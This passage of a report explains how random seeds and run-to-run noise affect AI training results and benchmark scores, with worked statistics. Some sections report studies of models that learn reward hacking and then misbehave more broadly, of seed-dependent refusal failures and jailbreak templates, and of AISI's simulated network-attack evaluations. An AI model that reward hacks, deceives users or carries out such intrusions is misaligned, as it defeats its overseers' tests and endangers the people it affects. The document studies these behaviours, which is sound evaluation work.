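### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Later stages of training cost less, so researchers repeat them more often. Five papers give an idea of how much runs usually vary. Four of them use reinforcement learning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code, *PRIOR* (2026) trains them to use tools to answer questions about images, and *SD-Search* (2026) and *DAGent* (2026) train them to search for information. The fifth, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tunes a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek.

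| Work | Seeds per method | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion parameters | 3 | About 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion parameters | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *PRIOR* | 3 | 0.19 or 1.08 points, depending on the starting model |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | 0.8 points |
| *DAGent* | 3 | Below 1.6 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 3 | 4.4 points |

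The table shows that a researcher can't safely borrow an error margin from another project. Even within *PRIOR*, the same reinforcement learning procedure gave very different standard deviations for two starting models, though three runs per model are too few to estimate these well. Because the works use different tests, the table can't be used to determine which kind of training is most stable.

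In the Greek experiment, the best and worst of three runs with the same settings differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the researchers calculated a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length, but another measure of their behaviour ranged from 3% to 41%.

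Which of two methods performs better sometimes depends on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a modified version called Cue-GRPO on competition maths problems.

| Training seed | One attempt: Cue-GRPO | One attempt: GRPO | 256 attempts: Cue-GRPO | 256 attempts: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
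| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

The "256 attempts" columns give the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. The new method scores higher on this measure with all three seeds. For a single attempt, it scores higher only with seed 42, which the researchers used for their main experiment. With that seed alone, the new method appears to improve single attempts by one point, but its average lead across the three seeds is about 0.1.

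*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found that results varied little between seeds on some language tasks and a great deal on others. It also tested the popular belief that seed 42 gives better results and found no evidence for it.

### Safety problems that depend on the seed

A safety evaluation often looks for behaviour that training didn't directly target, so a model's ordinary scores may not show how much that behaviour varies between runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and measured cognitive biases, such as judgements that change with the wording of a question. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another, while MMLU scores varied somewhat less.

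In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same data in five separate runs. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The models' answers were also partly random in this test, so not all of that gap came from training.

Models that learn to reward hack, which means getting a reward by exploiting faulty tests, can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether they could prevent this misbehavior by first training a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable. They ran the reinforcement learning five times without the documents and four times with them.

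The documents appeared to make the problem worse. Models that learned to reward hack had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents, and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them. Some models in the repeated runs never learned to reward hack, and these showed no similar rise in misalignment. Someone who trained a single model and got one of these could have concluded that the training was harmless.

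The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart are based on the evaluation samples from all the runs combined. They show how precisely the researchers measured the models they had, but can understate how much models from new training runs would differ. Jose and Stastny therefore also treat each training run as one observation. The actual division of the nine runs into groups of five and four gives the largest difference of the 126 possible divisions, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest this test can give with so few runs. This is good evidence of a difference in this setting, but the experiment used only one base model and one training environment.

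Chang and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and safety training. They trained 150 models, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining seeds per dataset and two safety-training seeds per pretrained model. For each harmful prompt in their main set, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, and they correlated these rates between pairs of models.

Models that differed only in the safety-training seed had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. A model's particular weaknesses therefore depended much more on its pretraining run than on the data. The data mattered more for the overall failure rate, explaining about 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These percentages are uncertain,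 and the models had at most one billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in frontier models.

### When a model is too expensive to train twice

Developers can reasonably object that they can't train a frontier model several times just to measure the role of luck, and for many purposes they don't need to. The public uses a particular trained model, so a safety evaluation has to test that one. The objection is weaker when a developer claims that a training method improves models or makes them safe. The high cost explains why evidence from repeated runs is missing, but a single run is still limited evidence about the method.

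One substitute is to repeat the training with smaller models. This can show whether a result is fragile, but not how much a large model's results would vary between runs, because variation doesn't always shrink with size. It was lower for the larger model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* but higher for the larger BERT, and both unusual runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size. Small models also can't show how reliably training produces an ability that only large ones have.

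Another substitute is to repeat only the last stage of training, which shows how much that stage's results vary by chance for one starting model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats every stage after pretraining with three seeds, so differences from an early stage can affect the later ones. Its researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may add variation because the model generates its own training responses. But the pretrained models stay the same, so the experiment can't show what a new pretraining run would change.

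Chang and colleagues identified the most effective of 91 attack templates against one model, then checked whether it was also the most effective against another. The same template was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. A developer who repeated only the safety training would underestimate how much the best attack depends on chance.

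Developers can also save money by repeating only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most experiments, but three seeds for the setting its conclusions depended on most. In that setting, the model's retrieval of exact text improved with two seeds and got slightly worse with the third, so the researchers also based their conclusion about retrieval on results from other settings. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the variation between seeds in those other settings unknown.

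If none of this is possible, the developer should limit the claim to the one model. The claim "This model scored 62%" requires only one training run, although the developer still has to measure how much the score changes when the same model repeats the test. One run is also enough to support the claim "This method can produce a model that deceives its users", if that run produced such a model. A very large improvement from one run may also be convincing if similar training runs have varied much less.

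It is much harder to show that a training method doesn't produce deceptive models than to show that one particular model isn't deceptive. If 30% of training runs produce the behaviour, a developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of never seeing it. Even with five runs, there is about a 17% chance that none of the models will have it. The developer can release a model that passes a thorough test, but should repeat the test on the next model trained the same way.

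## Differences between repeated runs of one trained system

Even a claim about one trained model is subject to chance, because the model can score differently each time it attempts the same tasks. Repeating an evaluation usually costs far less than retraining the model, but most papers on agents still report a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the score from a single run depends on chance.

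### The same agents on the same tasks, ten times

The researchers used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped using this benchmark in February 2026 because the company no longer considered it a useful measure of coding ability, so this section uses the results only to show how much scores vary.

The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model worked with two scaffolds. The researchers wrote nano-agent to be as simple as possible, while R2E-Gym has more features and is the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers used in training. Each pairing ran at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature zero, for a total of twelve configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 attempts.

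The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
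| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs within a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature. This gap tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the noise. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues (2026), cited by Bjarnason and colleagues, found a median of 1.2 points in their own experiments on the same benchmark.

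If the score from one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. If a developer changes an agent in a way that has no effect and runs the benchmark again, the new score will be at least two points higher about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of about this size from single runs, and they use their measurements to calculate how many runs a comparison needs.

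Some differences in the table are too large for noise to explain. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap that one run of each would have shown. Nano-agent also allowed 500 tool calls per attempt, compared with 100 for R2E-Gym.

The amount of noise depends on how many tasks there are and how often the agent solves each one. If p_i is the chance of solving task i, and attempts at different tasks are independent, then the score from one run of N tasks has the variance

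$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

A task adds the most to this sum when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points, so there must have been many tasks that the agent almost always solved or almost always failed.

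### How one different word can change the result

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier output. Once two runs differ by one token, the probabilities of all later tokens can change. For an agent, the difference grows when it affects a tool call, because different commands return different information.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages in a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

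In the run that began with "search", the agent guessed which file contained the class and looked only there. It guessed correctly but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the run that began with "check", the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

Two runs are not enough to establish that the 94th token decided the outcome. The unsuccessful run had found the correct file and might still have succeeded, so a later choice may have mattered more. Researchers could test this by restarting the agent many times from each version of that token and comparing the success rates.

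How early two runs first differ may not matter much either. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, but the standard deviation of the score was 1.0 points in both cases. Many early differences are probably harmless changes of wording.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more between runs as tasks become longer, because the runs have more chances to diverge. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

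One system's scores can differ widely between runs on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software, where most tasks take more than 100 steps. In one task, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim, record the bill and payment in an accounting program, and log the work in a third application. The score was the weighted share of checks that the final result passed. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so a single run of each could have shown either model far ahead.

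Shi and colleagues reset the software to the same starting state before every run, and concluded that the environment didn't cause the differences between runs. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a reset doesn't control how quickly each page loads. They attribute the differences to small variations in sampling, which lead the agent to make different early choices, such as which application to open first. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to finish. They chose this task to illustrate the problem, and an average over all 106 tasks in the benchmark would vary much less.

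### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model gives each possible next token a score, z. The software turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. This chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This requires no random numbers, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

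That would be true if the model calculated exactly the same scores every time. But computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

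On the left, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears. A model computes its scores with a great many additions, and changing their order can change the last digits. This usually has no effect. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks higher, and the answers can differ from that point on.

One trained system can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the load on the server varies, according to He and Thinking Machines Lab in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). They argue that this matters more than the explanation people often give, which is that the processor finishes parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive, and it can affect the order of the calculations. Someone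 who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers because other people were using the service.

Running the same model with the same settings on different processors may also produce different answers, according to Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose work on numerical differences Bjarnason and colleagues cite.

The Django example fits this explanation. The two runs diverged before the agent had used any tools, so the agent's environment could not have caused the difference. The problem also occurred when the researchers ran Qwen3-32B on their own processors, so it isn't limited to commercial services.

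Bjarnason and colleagues say that fully repeatable output is unachievable in practice. This may be too pessimistic, because Thinking Machines Lab released code intended to stop batch size from affecting a model's output. But most people who evaluate a model through a company's service can't choose the software that runs it.

In all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature zero makes scores less stable, but much better evidence that it doesn't make a single run reliable.

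Setting the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable can also misrepresent how well an agent will perform for users. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but only 19.2% at zero.

### Repeating a run with a fixed seed

At temperatures above zero, a sampling seed fixes the random numbers used to choose between tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. For example, the software might pick "search" if the random number is below 0.6 and "check" otherwise. If the number is extremely close to 0.6, a tiny rounding difference in the probabilities can move the boundary past that number and change which token is picked.

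Rerunning a system with the same random seed, even if the seed works perfectly, only reproduces the same run. This is useful for finding a bug or checking a published score, because another researcher can see exactly what the model did. But it doesn't show whether that run was lucky, no matter how many times it is repeated.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested how seeds affect the scores of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family of reasoning models. Other developers had built on these models and often claimed large improvements, which Sun and colleagues found hard to reproduce. They picked 16 seeds at random, ran each model 16 times with each seed and averaged the 16 scores for each seed.

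The results below are for AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths questions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few lucky answers can change the score substantially.

| Model size (parameters) | DeepSeek's published score | Average of 64 runs with changing seeds | Lowest and highest scores with a fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 31.2 | 18.3 to 36.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 54.4 | 41.7 to 65.0 |
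| 14 billion | 69.7 | 69.2 | 58.1 to 76.2 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 71.8 | 66.7 to 75.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 15 points higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model with its best seed scored almost seven points higher than the larger model with its worst. A developer who tried all 16 seeds could have published only the best result, a score 3 to 11 points above the same model's 64-run average.

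Averaging 16 runs did little to prevent this because runs with the same seed were often identical. Sun and colleagues used three tests and 16 seeds, which gives 48 combinations for each model. For the smallest model, the average never changed after the first run in 37 combinations. But for the 14-billion-parameter model, the average had still not settled after eight runs in 44 combinations. Fixing the seed can therefore fail to make a run reproducible and still leave the runs too similar to count as independent evidence.

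DeepSeek's reported scores don't seem to depend on a lucky seed. The company averaged 64 answers per question, and its AIME24 results are within about two points of the averages Sun and colleagues got when they varied the seed. When they repeated their 64 runs, the average changed by at most 1.4 points.

On GPQA-Diamond, the scores still differed after averaging. DeepSeek reported 33.8% for the smallest model, while Sun and colleagues got 40.3%, then 40.2% when they repeated the test. Their main setup always put the correct answer first, and they found that models generally scored lower when its position was random, so at least part of the gap is probably bias from the answer's position.

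### Succeeding once, at least once or every time

Two agents with the same average score can be very different to use. One might always solve the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on each task. Comparing three measures helps to tell them apart. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does, and pass^k is the chance that all k do.

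To estimate them, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes. For a task with s successes,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts. There are 45 ways to choose two of the attempts, and 21 of these pairs contain only failures. The other 24 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Only three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over its tasks.

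When k is 1, both measures equal the average score over all the runs. Many papers use the name pass@1 for the score from a single run, which estimates the same quantity less precisely.

For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. The last two figures can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks reliably and others almost never.

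Each measure suits a different use:

- Pass@1 tells a user what to expect from one attempt.
- Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can run the agent five times and has good tests to identify a working solution.
- Pass^5 is relevant to a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund request every day and has to get it right each time. The measure comes from tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents.

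Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly recommends choosing the measure whose idea of failure is closest to failure in actual use.

Pass@k can overstate a system's ability. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a pass@5 of 76%, but those guesses are useless without a way to tell which one is right. Across four models on SaaS-Bench, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt. The benchmark resets the software between attempts, but outside a benchmark, extra attempts can do damage. For example, a company that lets an agent retry an expense claim might pay it twice.

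Devstral-2 with nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. These figures are closer together than DeepSWE-preview's, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that better-performing models are more consistent. But Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym had the experiment's largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5, at 24.9 points, so consistency also depends on the scaffold.

That rise, from about 35% of the tasks solved with one attempt to about 60% with five, occurred at temperature zero. All three measures would have been equal if temperature zero had made every run identical.

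### Removing parts that can't affect the score

Researchers often test whether a component of an AI system is useful with an ablation, in which they remove the component and run the evaluation again. If they run each version only once, they can easily mistake random variation between runs for the effect of the component.

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) shows this with a system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A conventional search program lists possible diseases, and an agent called the Diagnostician ranks them. Three more agents then assess the top suggestion, propose a follow-up test and write a summary, but they can't change the ranking.

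Chen removed each of the three in turn and reran the system on 624 patients, once with lists of ten diseases and once with lists of thirty. The score was the percentage of patients for whom the system ranked the correct disease first. None of the removals should have changed the score, but the six differences ranged from −1.76 to +2.40 points. The largest, +2.40, came from removing the Narrator, the agent that writes the summary. Someone who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded that writing a summary made the diagnosis worse.

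The differences came from rerunning the Diagnostician at a temperature of 0.3. In one comparison, the result changed for 57 patients, and the Diagnostician had scored the diseases differently in all 57 cases.

A significance test would have prevented the mistake, but the p-value for the largest difference was 0.063, only just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A value that low is unsurprising among six comparisons. Chen recommends rerunning the unchanged system and reporting how much its score varies alongside any ablation results. Researchers should also check whether the component they removed could have affected the score at all.

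Chen's main results also come from single runs. Adding the Diagnostician to the search program raised the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first from 22.7% to 35.3%. Rerun noise of about 2.4 points is too small to explain that improvement, but it could explain many of the smaller gains that researchers attribute to adding another agent.

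## How many runs and tasks a conclusion needs

Repeating an evaluation shows how much a system's score varies on the same tasks, but not how much it would change with other tasks of the same kind. Evaluators who want to know how good the system is in general need to know both, so they have to decide how many tasks to include as well as how often to repeat them.

### Two sources of variance

Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, explains how the two sources combine in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If a system attempts each of N tasks R times, the variance of its average score is

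$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}\right)$$

The first term, σ²_task, measures how much the system's chance of success differs from task to task, and produces the task-sampling variance. The second, σ²_run, measures how much results on the same task differ between attempts, and produces the run-to-run variance. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

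DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks are a random sample from a large population, a single attempt at one task has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. The total standard error for one run is then √(0.226/500), or about 2.1 points. This corresponds to a variance of 4.51 squared points, of which 1.5², or 2.25, comes from differences between runs and the remaining 2.26 from task sampling.

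| Evaluation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run | 2.1 points |
| 500 tasks, ten runs | 1.6 points |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 tasks, one run | 0.7 points |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces the standard error as much as repeating the original tasks indefinitely. Ten runs of 500 tasks and one run of 5,000 tasks both take 5,000 attempts, but the run of 5,000 tasks gives less than half the standard error.

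Task-sampling variance doesn't matter if the benchmark contains every task of interest. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set of tasks benchmark accuracy, and for DeepSWE-preview its standard error would be 1.5 points after one run and 0.5 after ten. The standard error for generalized accuracy has to include both task-sampling variance and variance between runs.

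Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a single failure could mean that the task is unusually hard for the system or that the attempt was unlucky. Telling these explanations apart requires at least two attempts at each task.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2}$$

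This ratio is 1 if the system always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task. For DeepSWE-preview, it is 2.26/4.51, or about one half. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same name for a different ratio, the share of variance that comes from differences between systems, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They measured the ICC on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The models made 64 attempts at each question.

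| Benchmark | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 0.561 | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 0.735 | 0.496 |

Six other models scored between 0.617 and 0.713 on FRAMES. The ICC therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and an evaluator can't assume it will be one half.

The ICC reflects the relative size of the variance between questions and the variance between runs, not how large either one is, so an agent can have a higher ICC without being more consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of consistency and conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3. But their own figures imply that GPT-5's score on the 26 questions varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points compared with about 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a low ICC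 because it failed almost every question, so its results differed little from one question to another.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC estimate also took 8 to 16 attempts per question to settle on the first two levels of GAIA, and about 32 on Level 3. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64.

Most of this fall occurs because, with few attempts, each question's average is partly luck, and the usual formula counts that luck as a difference between questions. Wang corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of σ²_run/R from the variance of the question averages. In one test with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of a comparison's task-sampling variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 questions. With the correction, an evaluator may need far fewer than 32 attempts.

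Mustahsan and colleagues give one formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, as if each attempt were a new task. For DeepSWE-preview, this would give a standard error of 0.7 points after ten runs instead of 1.6. The intervals in their results are much wider than this formula would produce, so the intervals evidently include the task-sampling variance.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

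If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second exam may have been easier. The same gap is better evidence if both students took the same exam. A paired comparison uses this advantage by comparing the two systems' results task by task. The variance of the difference between systems A and B is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

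The covariance is large when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Wang found that language models with similar overall scores usually do, so pairing removes much of the task-sampling variance. Run-to-run variation is independent across systems, so pairing doesn't remove it, but averaging several runs reduces it.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, an older benchmark of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

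| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The two methods work much better together because either one alone leaves one source of variance in place. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

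A paired test on single runs takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose agent A solves 172 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 187, a gap of three points. Tasks that both agents solved, or that both failed, say nothing about which is better. If A alone solved w_A tasks and B alone solved w_B, then

$$z \approx \frac{w_B - w_A}{\sqrt{w_A + w_B}}$$

If B alone solved 64 tasks and A alone solved 49, z is 15/√113, or 1.4, and the p-value is 0.16. If the agents' results were more alike, so that B alone solved 30 tasks and A alone solved 15, the same three-point gap would give a z of 2.2 and a p-value of 0.03. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses the same two counts with a small correction.

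Published results often leave out the task-by-task data. Wang's rule of thumb for these cases is that the standard error of a paired difference between two single runs is usually close to √(p(1−p)/N), where p is either model's accuracy and N is the number of tasks. For two agents that solve about 34% of 500 tasks, this is 2.1 points, so a reader should be sceptical of a lead below about 4 points. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and may not hold for essays or other work that receives partial credit.

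Averaging enough runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. Enough runs will show clearly that B is better on this test, but the evaluator still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

### The number of runs needed to detect a difference

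An evaluator can calculate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, the same for both systems, and let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting. If each system has n independent runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. But a true difference of exactly that size would pass the threshold only half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Therefore

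$$\delta \geq (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

and solving for n gives

$$n \geq 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point difference requires 36 runs per system (35.3 rounded up), and detecting a two-point difference requires 9 (8.8 rounded up). Bjarnason and colleagues give the same figures in their table, which covers the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their 60,000-attempt study.

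| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. A stricter standard also requires more runs. For a two-point difference at σ = 1.5, a threshold of p < 0.01 requires 14 runs, and a 95% chance of detection at the usual threshold requires 15.

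The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their twelve configurations, and eleven passed, although ten runs are too few to reveal modest departures from normality.

It also assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. Two or three total scores give a very poor estimate, but the per-task results from two runs of a large benchmark contain much more information because, as Wang notes, each task provides evidence of how much results vary. If two runs of 500 tasks give different results on d tasks, the estimated variance between runs is d/(2 × 500²). With 112 such tasks, σ comes to 1.5 points. This works if attempts at different tasks are independent, so a server failure that affects many tasks at once would make the estimate too low.

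An evaluator who has only the total scores should report a wider interval to allow for the uncertainty in σ. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the average is ±3.7 points with three runs, ±1.9 with five and ±1.1 with ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed that reinforcement learning researchers used fewer runs as benchmarks needed more computation, and argued for reporting intervals even when only a few runs are feasible.

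The formula holds the task set fixed, so 36 runs can establish a one-point lead on these 500 tasks but not on similar ones. Suppose both agents have the task-sampling variance of DeepSWE-preview (2.26) and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. Task sampling alone then gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √(2 × 2.26 × 0.1), or about 0.7 points. More runs don't reduce this error, so as evidence about similar tasks, a one-point lead would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero and a two-point lead would be three.

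### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Some evaluations have only one or two tasks because each is so large. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, reports a test in which models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

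The success rate doubled, but this could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine successes in 20 attempts as fixed and calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the two checkpoints were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeeded, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the newer checkpoint has at least six successes. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten for a p-value below 0.05.

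The checkpoints may still have differed in quality. Taken separately, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%.

The results on the first network alone are weak evidence of improvement, but other results support AISI's description of the newer checkpoint as stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

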